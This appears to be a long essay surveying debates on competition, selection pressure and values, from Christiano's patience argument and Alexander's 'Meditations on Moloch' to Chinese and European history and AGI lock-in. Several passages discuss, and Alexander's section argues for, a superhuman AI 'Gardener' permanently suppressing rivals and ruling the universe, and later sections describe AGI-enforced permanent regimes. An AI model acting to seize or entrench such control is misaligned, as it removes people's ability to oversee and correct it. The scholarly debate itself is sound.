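Almost every long-range goal gives an agent the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend itself. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she starts by making people happy, he will take everything else, so she should first gather resources as fast as he does or join with others to stop him. While they both compete this way, selection doesn't favour his values over hers. Later writers called a version of this claim the strategy-stealing assumption.

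History seems to show the opposite, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals mostly follow drives instead of working backwards from a distant goal, so a creature multiplies only if it has drives that happen to make it multiply. Similarly, organisations that love expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that want it only as a means. The second is that humans can't copy their values exactly. To outlive its founder, a charity has to hire new staff, who slowly pull its aims back towards whatever people in general care about. Christiano expected machine intelligence to remove this limit, because the people or machines making the next generation could choose its values directly.

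He concluded that selection would then favour patience. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Selfish wishes about the near future would die out, leaving wishes about how society should look in the very long run. He thought these were mostly altruistic, though he admitted his evidence came largely from academics and intellectuals. He guessed that a world shaped by everybody's long-term wishes might be ten times worse, by his own values, than one shaped by those values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

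An example shows how little a long-lived agent loses by waiting. Suppose a race for unclaimed resources lasts 1,000 years and wealth earns 3% a year. Once everything is claimed, owners can spend the whole 3% without falling behind. Three agents start with equal wealth. The first is a fitness-maximiser who reinvests everything. The second spends 1% of her wealth each year on music and friends, so her wealth grows by only 2%. The third cares about the same things as the second but reinvests everything until the race ends.

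| | Wealth after 1,000 years (start = 1) | Share of the total | Spent on music and friends by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-maximiser | 6.9 trillion | about 50% | 0 |
| Spends as she goes | 398 million | 0.003% | 199 million |
| Waits | 6.9 trillion | about 50% | 0 |

After the race, the agent who waited has an income of about 206 billion a year. She can spend more on music and friends in less than nine hours than the other agent did in a thousand years. If she lives for another million years, waiting will have taken up only about 0.1% of her life.

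The example is more useful to someone who expects to live that long, or who trusts her heirs, than to someone who expects to die at 80. It also shows that waiting only preserves the shares agents start with. If the patient agent had started with 1% of the wealth and the fitness-maximiser with 99%, the fitness-maximiser would still own 99% at the end. Christiano would find even that fairly reassuring, because he suspected that explicit altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

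### The same strategy in space

Shulman had already applied a similar argument to space colonisation in 2012, as Brian Tomasik notes in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). In Hanson's model of the race for the stars, frontier colonists who devoted any resources to music fell behind. Shulman answered that a colony could skip music on the way and just carry an instruction to make some later.

A self-copying spacecraft would need a huge amount of data for navigation and manufacturing, so one more instruction would add almost nothing. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow a craft by a trillionth. On the 5,000-year journey in the earlier example, this would make the colonists about a sixth of a second late. He added that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so a tiny disadvantage has limited time to accumulate. By contrast, in an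 infinite universe with resources everywhere, the faster colonists would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything.

The instruction would also change what happens behind the frontier. Patient colonists could stop once they could no longer make a difference at the front, and use their star to support good lives, instead of hurrying after the front as Hanson had assumed. They would still use up a lot of resources while the race lasted, because their rivals would. A colony that stopped would also have to be able to defend its star against neighbours that were still racing. Patience therefore works only if defence takes fairly few resources, a condition that later writers discussed as defensive advantage.

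If this works, nobody has to choose between selection pressure and central power. Many groups with different values could race for resources, and each could then live as it liked on its own share. No central authority would have to decide which ways of life are valuable, and no group would need a ruler's permission to survive. However, everyone would have to live in much the same way during the race, so Mill's experiments in living would have to wait until it was over.

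### Tomasik's doubts

Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, accepts that far-sighted altruists could probably survive competition, but he doubts they would gain much ground. Corporations and governments may look less far ahead, but they are still very strategic, and he doesn't see how thinking about outcomes a million years away would help anyone displace them. Rich egoists can also invest in advanced AI, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist.

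The last point seems the strongest, because it separates patience from altruism. Christiano thought that people's wishes about their own lives would lose out to wishes about society's distant future, but for someone who lives that long, the two can be the same. At most, selection would remove short-sighted people, and the far-sighted survivors could be selfish or kind.

Tomasik also expects competition to remove much of today's altruism. Many acts of kindness come from emotions that nobody chose as part of a long-term plan, and an agent might have to drop those emotions to stay competitive. He thinks powerful agents will continue to cooperate because they benefit from it. He is much less sure that compassion will survive for those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals. He guesses that altruism will remain a minority value, with a balance between egoists and altruists similar to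 that among powerful people today. He starts from this assumption because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change. It is hard to know how much weight this assumption deserves in a world of uploads.

Tomasik still wasn't confident in central planning. He would be more hopeful about a future without unrestrained competition, but he warns that it could still contain enormous suffering. For example, its rulers might run detailed simulations of natural evolution that reproduce all its pain.

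### Values that are harder to pass on

Wei Dai had questioned Hanson about his colonisation model in 1998. In 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, a LessWrong discussion about how a small team might build a safe AI, he wrote that if AI developed gradually, only a singleton could prevent competition from changing humanity's values. Christiano replied that he didn't see why a singleton was necessary. He thought people needed a way to pass on values that are hard to write down, but that this was mostly a separate problem.

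Dai answered that he meant the values of humanity as a whole, which could change even if no individual's did. People whose values are easy to give to a machine, or who think they are, can use each new AI system as soon as it appears. His examples were people who want to turn the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and people who simply want to maximise complexity. A researcher who mainly wants academic fame can also go ahead at once. People who care about something harder to specify, or who worry about the distant future, must first work out how to make the system respect what they care about.

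Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and that wealth doubles with each year of using the latest AI. One group uses every new system immediately. The other spends one month a year checking that the new system shares its values, and its wealth does not grow during that month. After *t* years, the hasty group is richer by a factor of

2^(*t*/12)

The careful group's share falls from 50% to about 5% after 50 years and 0.3% after a century, without anyone changing their mind or stealing anything. If better methods cut the check from a month to three days, it would still have about 36% after a century.

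In the same discussion, Christiano accepted that a singleton could help by blocking a dangerous technology, as it could with any other technological risk, but he thought this was far from showing that a singleton was necessary. He favoured speeding up work on AI safety relative to AI itself, which would shorten the check in the example. Dai doubted that anyone could speed it up enough, because new kinds of AI would need new safety methods, which researchers could hardly develop before knowing what the AI looked like. The delay would therefore return with every advance. Secure property rights would protect what careful people already owned on Earth, but most new wealth would go to others.

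The example suggests that small, repeated delays matter a great deal, but nobody knows how long they would be. If they were as long as Dai feared, competition would favour simple values over complicated ones. Humour, friendship and art, which are hard to define, would be at a disadvantage, and values would become less diverse even though no ruler had suppressed any.

### Whether values stay fixed

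Compete-now-spend-later works only if agents can keep their values fixed through a long competition, and can do so without falling behind. In the example of the race, the patient agent still wanted music after a thousand years. Suppose instead that in each year a fraction *d* of such agents' wealth passes to agents who want growth for its own sake, because their owners or their heirs have changed. The share of the original wealth and its growth that still serves the old values after 1,000 years is

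(1 − *d*)^1000

This is 90% if *d* is 0.01% a year, 37% if it is 0.1%, and 0.004% if it is 1%. At 1%, the old values would do slightly worse than if their holders had spent 1% of their wealth every year from the start.

Exact copying could reduce this loss enormously, but it protects only a mind that stays the same, and a competitor usually has to improve. Shulman himself warned in 2010 that if a change to an upload raised its productivity but risked changing its values, competition might force everyone to adopt it. An agent could keep its values by refusing the change, but it would then lose its share.

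When a reader pressed Christiano on this, he agreed that values might change in important ways in the short term, particularly during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this possibility. He put the probability that people would handle the problem between 50% and 90%. In the same exchange, a reader suggested that the first agents able to hold their values steady might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if they could survive as a singleton. If so, competition might change the values that compete-now-spend-later was supposed to save before that strategy became possible.

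In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson later argued that with enough selection, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, would come to directly value having more descendants. This could happen even if some agents began as perfectly patient, behaving during the competition exactly like agents who value growth for its own sake. Patient agents who decided too early that the competition was over would start spending and fall behind, while those who never decided it was over would not. Selection would therefore favor agents who had lost the ability to stop competing.

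Holding values fixed would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. Christiano believed that most people want their values to improve through reflection and dislike locking in hasty ones. An agent would therefore need to accept changes that come from better reasons and reject those that merely help it compete, though people may disagree about which changes are which. Tomasik expects values to change unpredictably even without selection pressure, and he thinks some people will welcome the result as moral progress while others will be horrified by the loss of the old values.

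## From 2014: Alexander's case for a protective ruler and Hanson's defence of competition

Christiano thought that agents with good values could compete as hard as anyone and enjoy the results later. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), by contrast, argued in *Meditations on Moloch* that competition would eventually strip away everything people care about, and that only a ruler far more capable than any human could prevent this. Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly burned their children in exchange for victory in war. Alexander uses the name for any process that makes people give up what they love in order to win.

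### How competitors trade values away

Most of Alexander's fourteen examples have the same form. Several parties compete for something, and one of them finds it can do better by giving up something else it values. Its rivals must then do the same or fall behind. Once they have all done it, nobody is ahead, but everyone has lost what they gave up. For example, parents compete for houses near good schools, and a family can outbid the others if both parents take jobs. When every family does this, house prices rise, the same families end up in the same houses, and the parents see less of their children.

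Another example is closer to Bostrom's argument. An island can feed ten thousand rats, some of which make art. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out.

A third example comes from an earlier essay in which Alexander criticised libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A farm can stop its waste with a filter that costs $300 a month.

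| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $500 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farm gains $299 a month by switching off its filter, whatever the others do. If they all switch theirs off, each farm's monthly profit falls from $700 to zero.

The farmers can see what is happening, and all of them would welcome a rule that made everyone use a filter, so an agreement could save the lake immediately. The rats lose their art even if every artist keeps making it for life, because the change comes from which rats survive. An agreement would save art only if it also bound the rats who don't care about it. Alexander treats these as one problem, which makes it look larger and more uniform than it is.

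Building on a remark by Bostrom, he also describes a trap that doesn't depend on rivalry. In his example, a country has two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule or speaks against them. If people expect each other to obey, the rules can last even though every citizen hates them. If the rules covered the whole world, they would amount to a singleton without a ruler, like the universal moral code Bostrom described.

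Some critics find this implausible because a family could admit over dinner that they all hate the rules, then tell their friends, and the system would collapse. That depends on people trusting their relatives not to report them, and the totalitarian states Caplan studied worked hard to destroy such trust.

### Four limits, and why technology weakens them

Alexander asks why the world isn't already much worse, and gives four reasons:

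- There are resources to spare. Like Hanson, he thinks we live in a rare period of plenty, when people can make music without going hungry for it.
- Bodies have limits. A slave owner who allowed no food or sleep would soon get less work done, and a woman can have only about one baby every nine months.
- Some competitions reward people for pleasing others. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans like and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept.
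- People coordinate. Governments, guilds, schools and groups of friends agree on rules and punish those who break them.

The body's physical limits may not protect people much from competition. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slave owners often paid wages because they couldn't watch skilled slaves all day, and that the cruelty of the American South was probably inefficient. But many economic historians think slavery in the South was profitable. If they are right, competition can sustain a level of cruelty that almost nobody would defend.

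The rewards for pleasing others are also fragile. The plantation could use a pesticide that made its customers ill, if they didn't know. If a machine could pick coffee more cheaply, the owner would no longer have to please the workers, and without wages, they couldn't be customers either. Alexander expects technology to put more and more people in this position, until markets serve hardly anyone's wishes. He thinks elections have the same weakness, because better propaganda would let politicians win votes without governing well.

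Persuasion currently reinforces the limit on reproduction. Members of the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim for very large families, have calculated that they could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations if they had eight children per couple and everyone else had two. The arithmetic is right because their numbers would quadruple each generation. But they also report that about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that were true of their own children, only 1.6 of each couple's eight would stay, and the movement would shrink by a fifth each generation. If its members could copy themselves as adults, the copies would start with the same beliefs, and far fewer might leave.

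Alexander sees coordination as the only good reason for hope, and he thinks technology could strengthen or weaken it. The internet helps people organise, but it also lets them build markets that no government can trace or shut down. No human agreement could bind an AI system more powerful than all of humanity combined.

### Why he wanted a "Gardener"

The political writer Warg Franklin had proposed using strict hierarchy and tradition to protect one society from competition. Alexander sympathised with the aim but thought the society would fail. Diseases, ideas, armies, cheaper goods and disasters from elsewhere would still reach it. It could fall behind, abandon its protections, or put more and more of its resources into isolating itself.

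This is Bostrom's step from one society to the whole world, with the cost of the wall added. An invented example shows how that cost could grow. A walled society and its rivals start with equal incomes. Its income grows by 2% a year and theirs by 3%, and to stay safe it must spend 5% of what they earn on defence. After *t* years, defence takes up this share of its own income:

5% × (1.03/1.02)^*t*

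The share reaches 20% after about 142 years and 100% after 307. If safety cost only 1% of the rivals' income, the share would take about 472 years to reach 100%. These figures assume that the cost of defence rises in proportion to the attackers' wealth. A country that could deter any attacker with a fixed number of weapons would avoid this problem.

A society could stop people within its borders from trading values away by giving one person complete control. Alexander thinks this is the best argument for monarchy, because a king who has permanently won can order everyone to cooperate. But more central control brings a greater risk of a Stalin, while less leaves people in more traps, and he admits that he has no good answer to this problem for human governments. Readers of the essay pointed out that kings have not permanently won, because they depend on generals and officials who might replace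 them. Kings therefore have to keep those people content, often at everyone else's expense.

Alexander's solution was a superhuman machine. He expected that once people built machines smarter than themselves, those machines would design still smarter ones, so quickly that the first to get ahead could permanently suppress its rivals. If that machine shared human values, people could pursue art, science and love without having to compete for survival. He called this ruler a "Gardener" and wanted it to rule the entire universe, because anything outside its control could restart the competition.

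A machine that needs no generals would solve the king's problem of depending on other people. But that dependence also limits the harm a king can do. A Gardener with bad values could ignore everyone, so no one could be the master's master Kant asked about.

Alexander says little about whose values the Gardener would follow. Near the start of the essay, he remarks that two completely opposite utopias could both sound better than the world we have. A Gardener would have to pick one or allow both, and people would disagree about the limits of what it should allow.

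### How much kindness it would take

Some critics replied that Alexander's examples work only if people are almost entirely selfish. Many people cooperate with strangers even when they could gain by cheating, and they make contracts. The fish farmers, for example, could sign a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign. A farmer who signs loses nothing if somebody refuses, and earns $700 a month instead of nothing if everyone agrees. A court could then fine anyone who switches off a filter.

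One farmer might refuse to sign unless all the others paid him. Each of them would be better off paying anything under $700 a month than letting the agreement fail, so he could demand almost $700,000 a month in total. If several farmers tried this, there might be no agreement. A court could prevent it by ruling that nobody had a right to pollute the lake. This solution relies on an authority above the farmers, but sovereign states have no court above them that can reliably enforce its rulings.

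We can check how much kindness would be enough without a court. Suppose a farmer cares about each dollar another farm loses as much as about a fraction *a* of a dollar of his own. If he switches off his filter, he gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total, so he keeps it on if

999*a* ≥ 299

This requires *a* to be about 0.3, and few people care that much about their competitors. But a farmer who wouldn't give up $299 for the lake might well give up 30 cents to punish someone who polluted it. If all the other farmers did this, and every cent they spent cost the polluter a cent, he would lose $299.70 and gain only $299. A little public spirit can therefore be enough to deter pollution if people use it to enforce rules.

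The critics' reply is convincing for fisheries but much less so for the rats, because it relies on traits that selection pressure might weaken. People who leave the punishing to others save 30 cents each time, which hardly matters on a lake. Over thousands of generations at subsistence, though, that saving puts those who punish at the same kind of small disadvantage that ended the rats' art. Tomasik also expected competition to remove much of today's kindness.

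### Why so much has survived

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) starts from the fact that the world is full of good things. He argues that people who share Alexander's despair picture life as perfect competition, an economic model that real markets rarely match. In this model, many firms sell identical goods, anyone can enter the market, everyone knows everything and transport is free, so the price falls to the cost of making one more unit and a firm that spends anything on kindness goes bankrupt.

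Mowshowitz goes through the fourteen examples and finds that most have turned out better than the theory suggests. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break. Companies rarely sell poisoned coffee. For many years, America complained that allies such as Japan spent too little on their armies. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, scientists have organised to expose bad statistics, and even people in Malthusian conditions usually had lives outside work. He doubts that luck explains so many good outcomes, and thinks Alexander's list of four reasons is incomplete.

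Mowshowitz also suggests, though he admits he has not yet justified it, that when people give up everything else they value, they do it so that others will notice, and that the sacrifice rarely makes them more efficient. An employee who stays at the office until midnight may get no more done than one who goes home at six, but she looks more committed. If Mowshowitz is right, some of what looks like selection pressure is a contest to display loyalty, and a central authority could easily make that contest worse, because everybody would have the same superiors to impress.

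Mowshowitz concedes that none of this would hold against a superhuman AI or another very strong optimiser, so he disagrees with Alexander mostly about the present. His list is good evidence that competition today leaves room for many things besides winning, but not that it always will. In the growth example at the start, the slower type still made up 91% of the population after 236 years, even though its share was shrinking.

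### Hanson's answer

In a later reply to Alexander, Hanson defended competition, arguing that it has had plenty of time to destroy all value and hasn't done so. Life has competed for four billion years, animals have had brains for at least half a billion, and in his view the lives of creatures with brains, including the hundred billion or so humans, have on average been worth living. Many people would dispute this about wild animals, most of which die young. There has also been nothing in that history like uploads that can copy themselves in a day.

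Hanson also asked what the Gardener would preserve. Nobody wants to keep today's taste in songs forever. If our descendants communicated mostly by text, they might lose interest in music but enjoy other arts, and he didn't think that would be terrible. Alexander seems to want values fixed at some level between a taste for particular songs and the wish to have descendants, but he doesn't say which. Hanson saw no reason why others should agree with Alexander's choice. The Gardener would prevent harmless changes if the level were too specific and protect very little if it were too general.

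Their disagreement about risk is easy to express. Let *v* be the value of a future shaped by competition, as a share of the best possible future, and let *p* be the chance that an attempt to create a Gardener succeeds. If success brings the best future and failure brings nothing of value, the attempt is worth making only if

*p* > *v*

Alexander thinks *v* is close to zero, so even a small chance of success would justify trying. If *v* were 0.4, the attempt would need a better than 40% chance of success, and a higher chance still if a failed Gardener could make the world worse than empty. Hanson thinks *v* is well above zero and the risks are enormous.

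Some readers told Hanson that he had misunderstood the essay, and that Alexander was only complaining about situations in which everyone chooses sensibly and ends up worse off. Hanson replied that this would not be an argument for an all-powerful machine. He thought the usual remedy was for people to try a new arrangement on a small scale and for others to copy it if it works. That is close to Mill's view of how good customs spread, and it requires a place where people can try the new arrangement.

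Hanson's main positive claim is that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for what he calls "system rot and suicide". On this view, governments grow rigid and wasteful unless rivals can overtake them, and a world government would have no rivals, as Bostrom had acknowledged. Hanson also feared that central rulers would stop people from settling distant places that would be hard to control. Even a well-meaning authority would have a reason to do this, like the singleton in Bostrom's footnote, which puts off settling space until it can guarantee the colonists' obedience.

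### China and Europe as a test

Historians have often compared China, usually a single empire, with Europe, divided since the fall of Rome. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, studied the causes and effects of this difference by comparing China proper with western Europe, two farming regions of roughly equal size. One authority ruled all the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. No European empire after Rome united a large part of the continent for more than a few decades.

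| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Fewer than 80 in total, AD 0–1800 | 37 in AD 600, 114 in 1300 |
| Wars before 1750 with over 5 million estimated deaths | 5 | 2 |
| Tax per person in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 |
| Tax in 1750 as a share of the cost of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |

They explain the difference by where attacks came from. China faced one severe threat, from horsemen on the steppe to its north, while Europe faced weaker threats from several sides, including Vikings, Arabs and Magyars. In their model, a continent is a line, and an army loses strength with the square of its distance from its capital. A single capital in the middle is half the continent away from each end. If there are two states, each with a capital in the middle of its own half, each capital is only a quarter of the continent from the end it defends, so its army loses only a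 quarter as much strength on the way. Two states may therefore defend the continent better than one when attackers come from both ends. If all the attackers come from one end, a single empire does better because it can use the whole continent's taxes there.

Ten decades of peace or war would prove little, so Ko and colleagues used records that run from 220 BC to AD 1839. An extra nomadic attack in a decade went with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the chance that China was united in that decade, and a rise of about 2 points in the next. Unity tends to persist, so the long-run effect is larger:

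(−0.012 + 0.0196) / (1 − 0.906 + 0.283 − 0.256) ≈ 0.063

The numbers subtracted from 1 measure how much unity in one decade depends on unity in the previous three. Each extra attack therefore raised the long-run chance of unity by about 6 percentage points, or 8 by a second method. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade. The location of the capital also fits. China was united for 1,418 years between 221 BC and 1911, and for 1,187 of them its capital was Chang'an or Beijing, near the northern frontier and far from most of the people.

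### What unity and division cost

Because Europe was divided, its states had to arm against each other as well as against outsiders, which largely explains why Europeans paid much higher taxes than the Chinese. In the model of Ko and colleagues, an empire without outside enemies spends nothing on its army, while two rival states always spend something. European states also fought wars constantly, and the Thirty Years War of the 17th century killed as many people as the worst conflicts in Chinese history.

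But when the Chinese empire collapsed, the effects reached all of China. During the Mongol invasions of the 13th century, China's population fell by around 30 million, or roughly a third. The fall of the next dynasty may have reduced it by up to a quarter again. After Rome fell, Europe's population collapsed across the continent only once, because of a plague. The figures for deaths are highly speculative. In official records, China's population fell from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million, because much of the apparent loss came from officials no longer counting properly.

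Ko and colleagues conjecture that these disasters help to explain why China did not industrialise first. Before modern records, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so it grew slowly with the population and vanished quickly when many people died. A divided continent lost less at once. This supports a different claim from Hanson's. In their account, division helps because more of the land has an army nearby, and rivals don't have to improve each other's governments.

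Other scholars make an argument closer to Hanson's. Jared Diamond, whom Ko and colleagues quote, argued that Europe had many competing centres of innovation, while in China one despot's decision could halt innovation and repeatedly did. Joel Mokyr noted that many of Europe's most original thinkers took advantage of the rivalry between states. This fits Hanson's fear of rulers who block what they cannot control, though examples of particular despots do not show how often such rulers did more harm than good.

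The Chinese evidence on whether governments decay without rivals is mixed. In 1755, the Qing dynasty conquered the last great nomadic empire in Asia. Its real military spending then fell steadily until the 1850s, by which time European navies could defeat it. The government seems to have grown weak once its old rival had gone. However, cutting military spending does harm only if an enemy appears. A true world state would have no outside enemies, so the same cuts would be a gain.

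China also built some of its most effective institutions under unified rule. Over many centuries, its dynasties developed the imperial examinations, which selected officials by written tests and reduced the power of great local families. Periods of disunity became shorter, especially after 1300. This history counts against the claim that only rivalry between rulers can improve a government. But the examinations also trained officials to be obedient, and an institution that strengthens a government doesn't necessarily help it notice its mistakes.

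When a dynasty decayed beyond repair, rebels, rival generals or steppe conquerors replaced it. China therefore always had competition at the largest scale, in Hanson's sense. Its history suggests that outside competition can end a failed regime, but that millions of people may die in the process.

### From two continents to one world

Two regions are a very small sample, and they differ in much more than their number of states. Ko and colleagues mention mountains, the flooding of the Yellow River, writing systems and the power of the Catholic Church as other possible causes of unity or division, and any of these might also have affected growth. Their explanation doesn't account for why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had weakened. Their long statistical series covers only China, because comparable data for Europe exist only once per century, and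 they use it to test the causes of unity, not its effects. Europe also attracts attention because it grew rich, whereas India was also divided for much of its history and didn't industrialise first.

The model shows how a world state would differ from the Chinese empire. Division beats unity against attacks from several sides only if armies lose a lot of strength over distance. They did when soldiers needed porters to carry their food, but a government with instant communication and long-range weapons might defend every border from one centre. Modern weapons also make division more dangerous, since Europe could recover from the Thirty Years War but might not recover from a nuclear one. However, attacks from the steppe pushed China to reunify after each collapse, and no outsider would do this for a divided world.

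Taxes might not stay low after the change either. In the model, an emperor taxes lightly because people he fails to protect may revolt, and a tax cut can be cheaper than a larger army. Without an outside enemy, he no longer has to compensate people for poor protection, so he taxes as heavily as rival kings would and keeps the money they would have spent on soldiers. A world ruler nobody could overthrow would have even less reason to share it. Alexander hoped to build a generous ruler, but the model leaves out such rulers and includes nothing that would make a ruler generous.

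## From 2022: whether a singleton could last, and what else could stop competition

Every Chinese dynasty eventually fell, and if a singleton fell too, competition would start again. Permanent protection would therefore require an authority that could keep the same values for millions of years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this possible. AGI means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. The philosopher William MacAskill took the argument further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

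### How a regime could become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and only a few of the possibilities have a real chance afterwards. A locked-in world could still go through booms and busts forever, or have rulers who are free to change its laws but never want to.

Past regimes changed largely because their rulers died and the successors disagreed with them. Written instructions helped only a little, since they leave things out and someone has to interpret them. An AGI could take the successors' place. MacAskill describes four steps:

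1. The rulers give an AGI the goal of enforcing their constitution.
2. They give it the power to do so, for example by making every military and police machine obey the constitution.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. From time to time, they reload the original and ask it whether later versions still follow the constitution.

The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

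Storing the AGI's file is the easy part. Suppose the file contains 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a machine compares the copies and resets each bit to the majority value. With three copies, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least two of them. For any given bit, the yearly chance of this is about three in a trillion.

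| Copies | Errors that survive the yearly comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 30 a year |
| 5 | 1 every 10,000 years |
| 9 | about a one-in-a-million chance of even one in a billion years |

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Comparing them would not reveal a mistake in the original or stop a saboteur who could reach most of them. Giving an AGI exactly the intended goal is also much harder than storing that goal, and today's methods can't guarantee success.

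Human rulers might become permanent too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Other rulers might let people die but choose the preferences of each new generation. A regime that designed its citizens to like their leader would hardly need a secret police, unlike the totalitarian rulers Caplan describes, who had to frighten people into obedience.

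People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and MacAskill thinks communities might press their members to make approved attitudes lasting in the same way. Some of these changes would persist because they remove any wish to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, immortal rulers and designed children could both end it.

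Rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. In one of MacAskill's examples, the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose each stage carries a 10% risk that the regime will fall. The regime then has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which take 10,230 years. With the same 10% risk in every decade, it would have a 35% chance of lasting one century. Even with the longer stages, a constant risk per stage would eventually bring down almost every regime. But if the risk started at 20% and halved at each stage, the chance of lasting forever would be about 65%.

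MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The figure would be the same if there were a one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century and a two-in-three chance that nothing is. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of over one in three that an "intelligence explosion" will begin within ten years, meaning a period when AI systems improve AI so quickly that many of these technologies arrive close together.

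MacAskill cites religious and political purges as evidence that rulers would use such powers. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. The English case shows that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs, but also that a successor could quickly undo the attempt once the ruler died.

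### Whether selection would continue inside

Competition would continue within a regime even if its central values were permanent. Officials would still compete for promotion, agencies for budgets, and advocates of rival interpretations of the constitution for followers. Whatever succeeds in these contests will become more common, whether or not it serves the regime's purpose.

For example, suppose the authority runs 1,000 identical inspection offices. Each year it copies the offices that close the most cases and shuts the slowest. One office starts to skip difficult cases, and offices of this kind multiply 10% faster than the rest. They make up half of the total after about 72 years, although nobody in charge wanted laxer inspections. If the authority reloads the original version in every office once a decade, the lax kind never grows beyond two or three offices, because each reset stops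 the change from being passed on.

But a reset also erases whatever the offices have learned. If a later version of the AGI disagrees with the original, it may have drifted, or it may understand something the original never encountered. The authority must then choose, like Christiano's patient agents, between preserving its mistakes and letting selection change its values.

Cancer is the best-studied example of selection among the parts of a larger whole. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA. Some of these errors make a cell divide faster, and its daughter cells inherit them. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, yet many people never get cancer, and most who do get it late in life. The body repairs most copying errors, makes many damaged cells kill themselves and limits how often most cells can divide. The skin and the gut also shed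 cells constantly, which removes most mutants before they can spread.

Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, uses "management" to mean processes that reward the parts of a whole for cooperating and suppress free-riders. He finds such processes in early cells, insect colonies, firms and states. They don't always need a ruler, since insects in a colony keep one another in line through inherited tendencies.

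Stewart also expects global governance to increase diversity, because cooperation lets the parts specialise. Bodies are partial evidence for this, since nerve cells and liver cells are extremely different. But these cells carry almost the same genes, serve the same body and cannot leave it. A society that resembled a body would have very diverse traits but very little diversity of values or institutions.

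The body even uses selection to improve its antibodies. During an infection, some immune cells rapidly mutate their antibody genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the germ multiply. A singleton could similarly run experiments among its members and copy the best results. The method is risky, however, because many lymphomas (cancers of immune cells) begin in cells that have gone through this mutation and selection.

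Bodies evolved such good controls because they competed with each other, and animals that died of cancer when young left fewer offspring. Elephants have far more cells than humans but seem to die of cancer less often, probably in part because they have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one. Selection couldn't improve a singleton in this way because, as Stewart points out, there can be only one global organisation at a time, and it would have no rivals on Earth. He concludes that people would have to design it with foresight.

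An animal also has to stay healthy only long enough to raise young, and each of its young starts again from a single cell. A permanent singleton would be more like a single animal that must never get a fatal cancer. Reloading the original AGI would be its closest equivalent to a new start.

Unlike cells, officials can also plan. A faction might study the inspectors, recruit allies and wait for a good moment to act. It could also go on running a government after taking it over, whereas a tumour usually dies with the body it kills. Staffing the regime with copies of one loyal mind, as Shulman imagined, would reduce this danger but remove most of the diversity among its officials.

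### Assadi's three conditions

A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether natural selection would continue if there were several undying institutions with conflicting values. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could stop natural selection, including possibilities other than a singleton. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone only half satisfied still counts as chosen, as does competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

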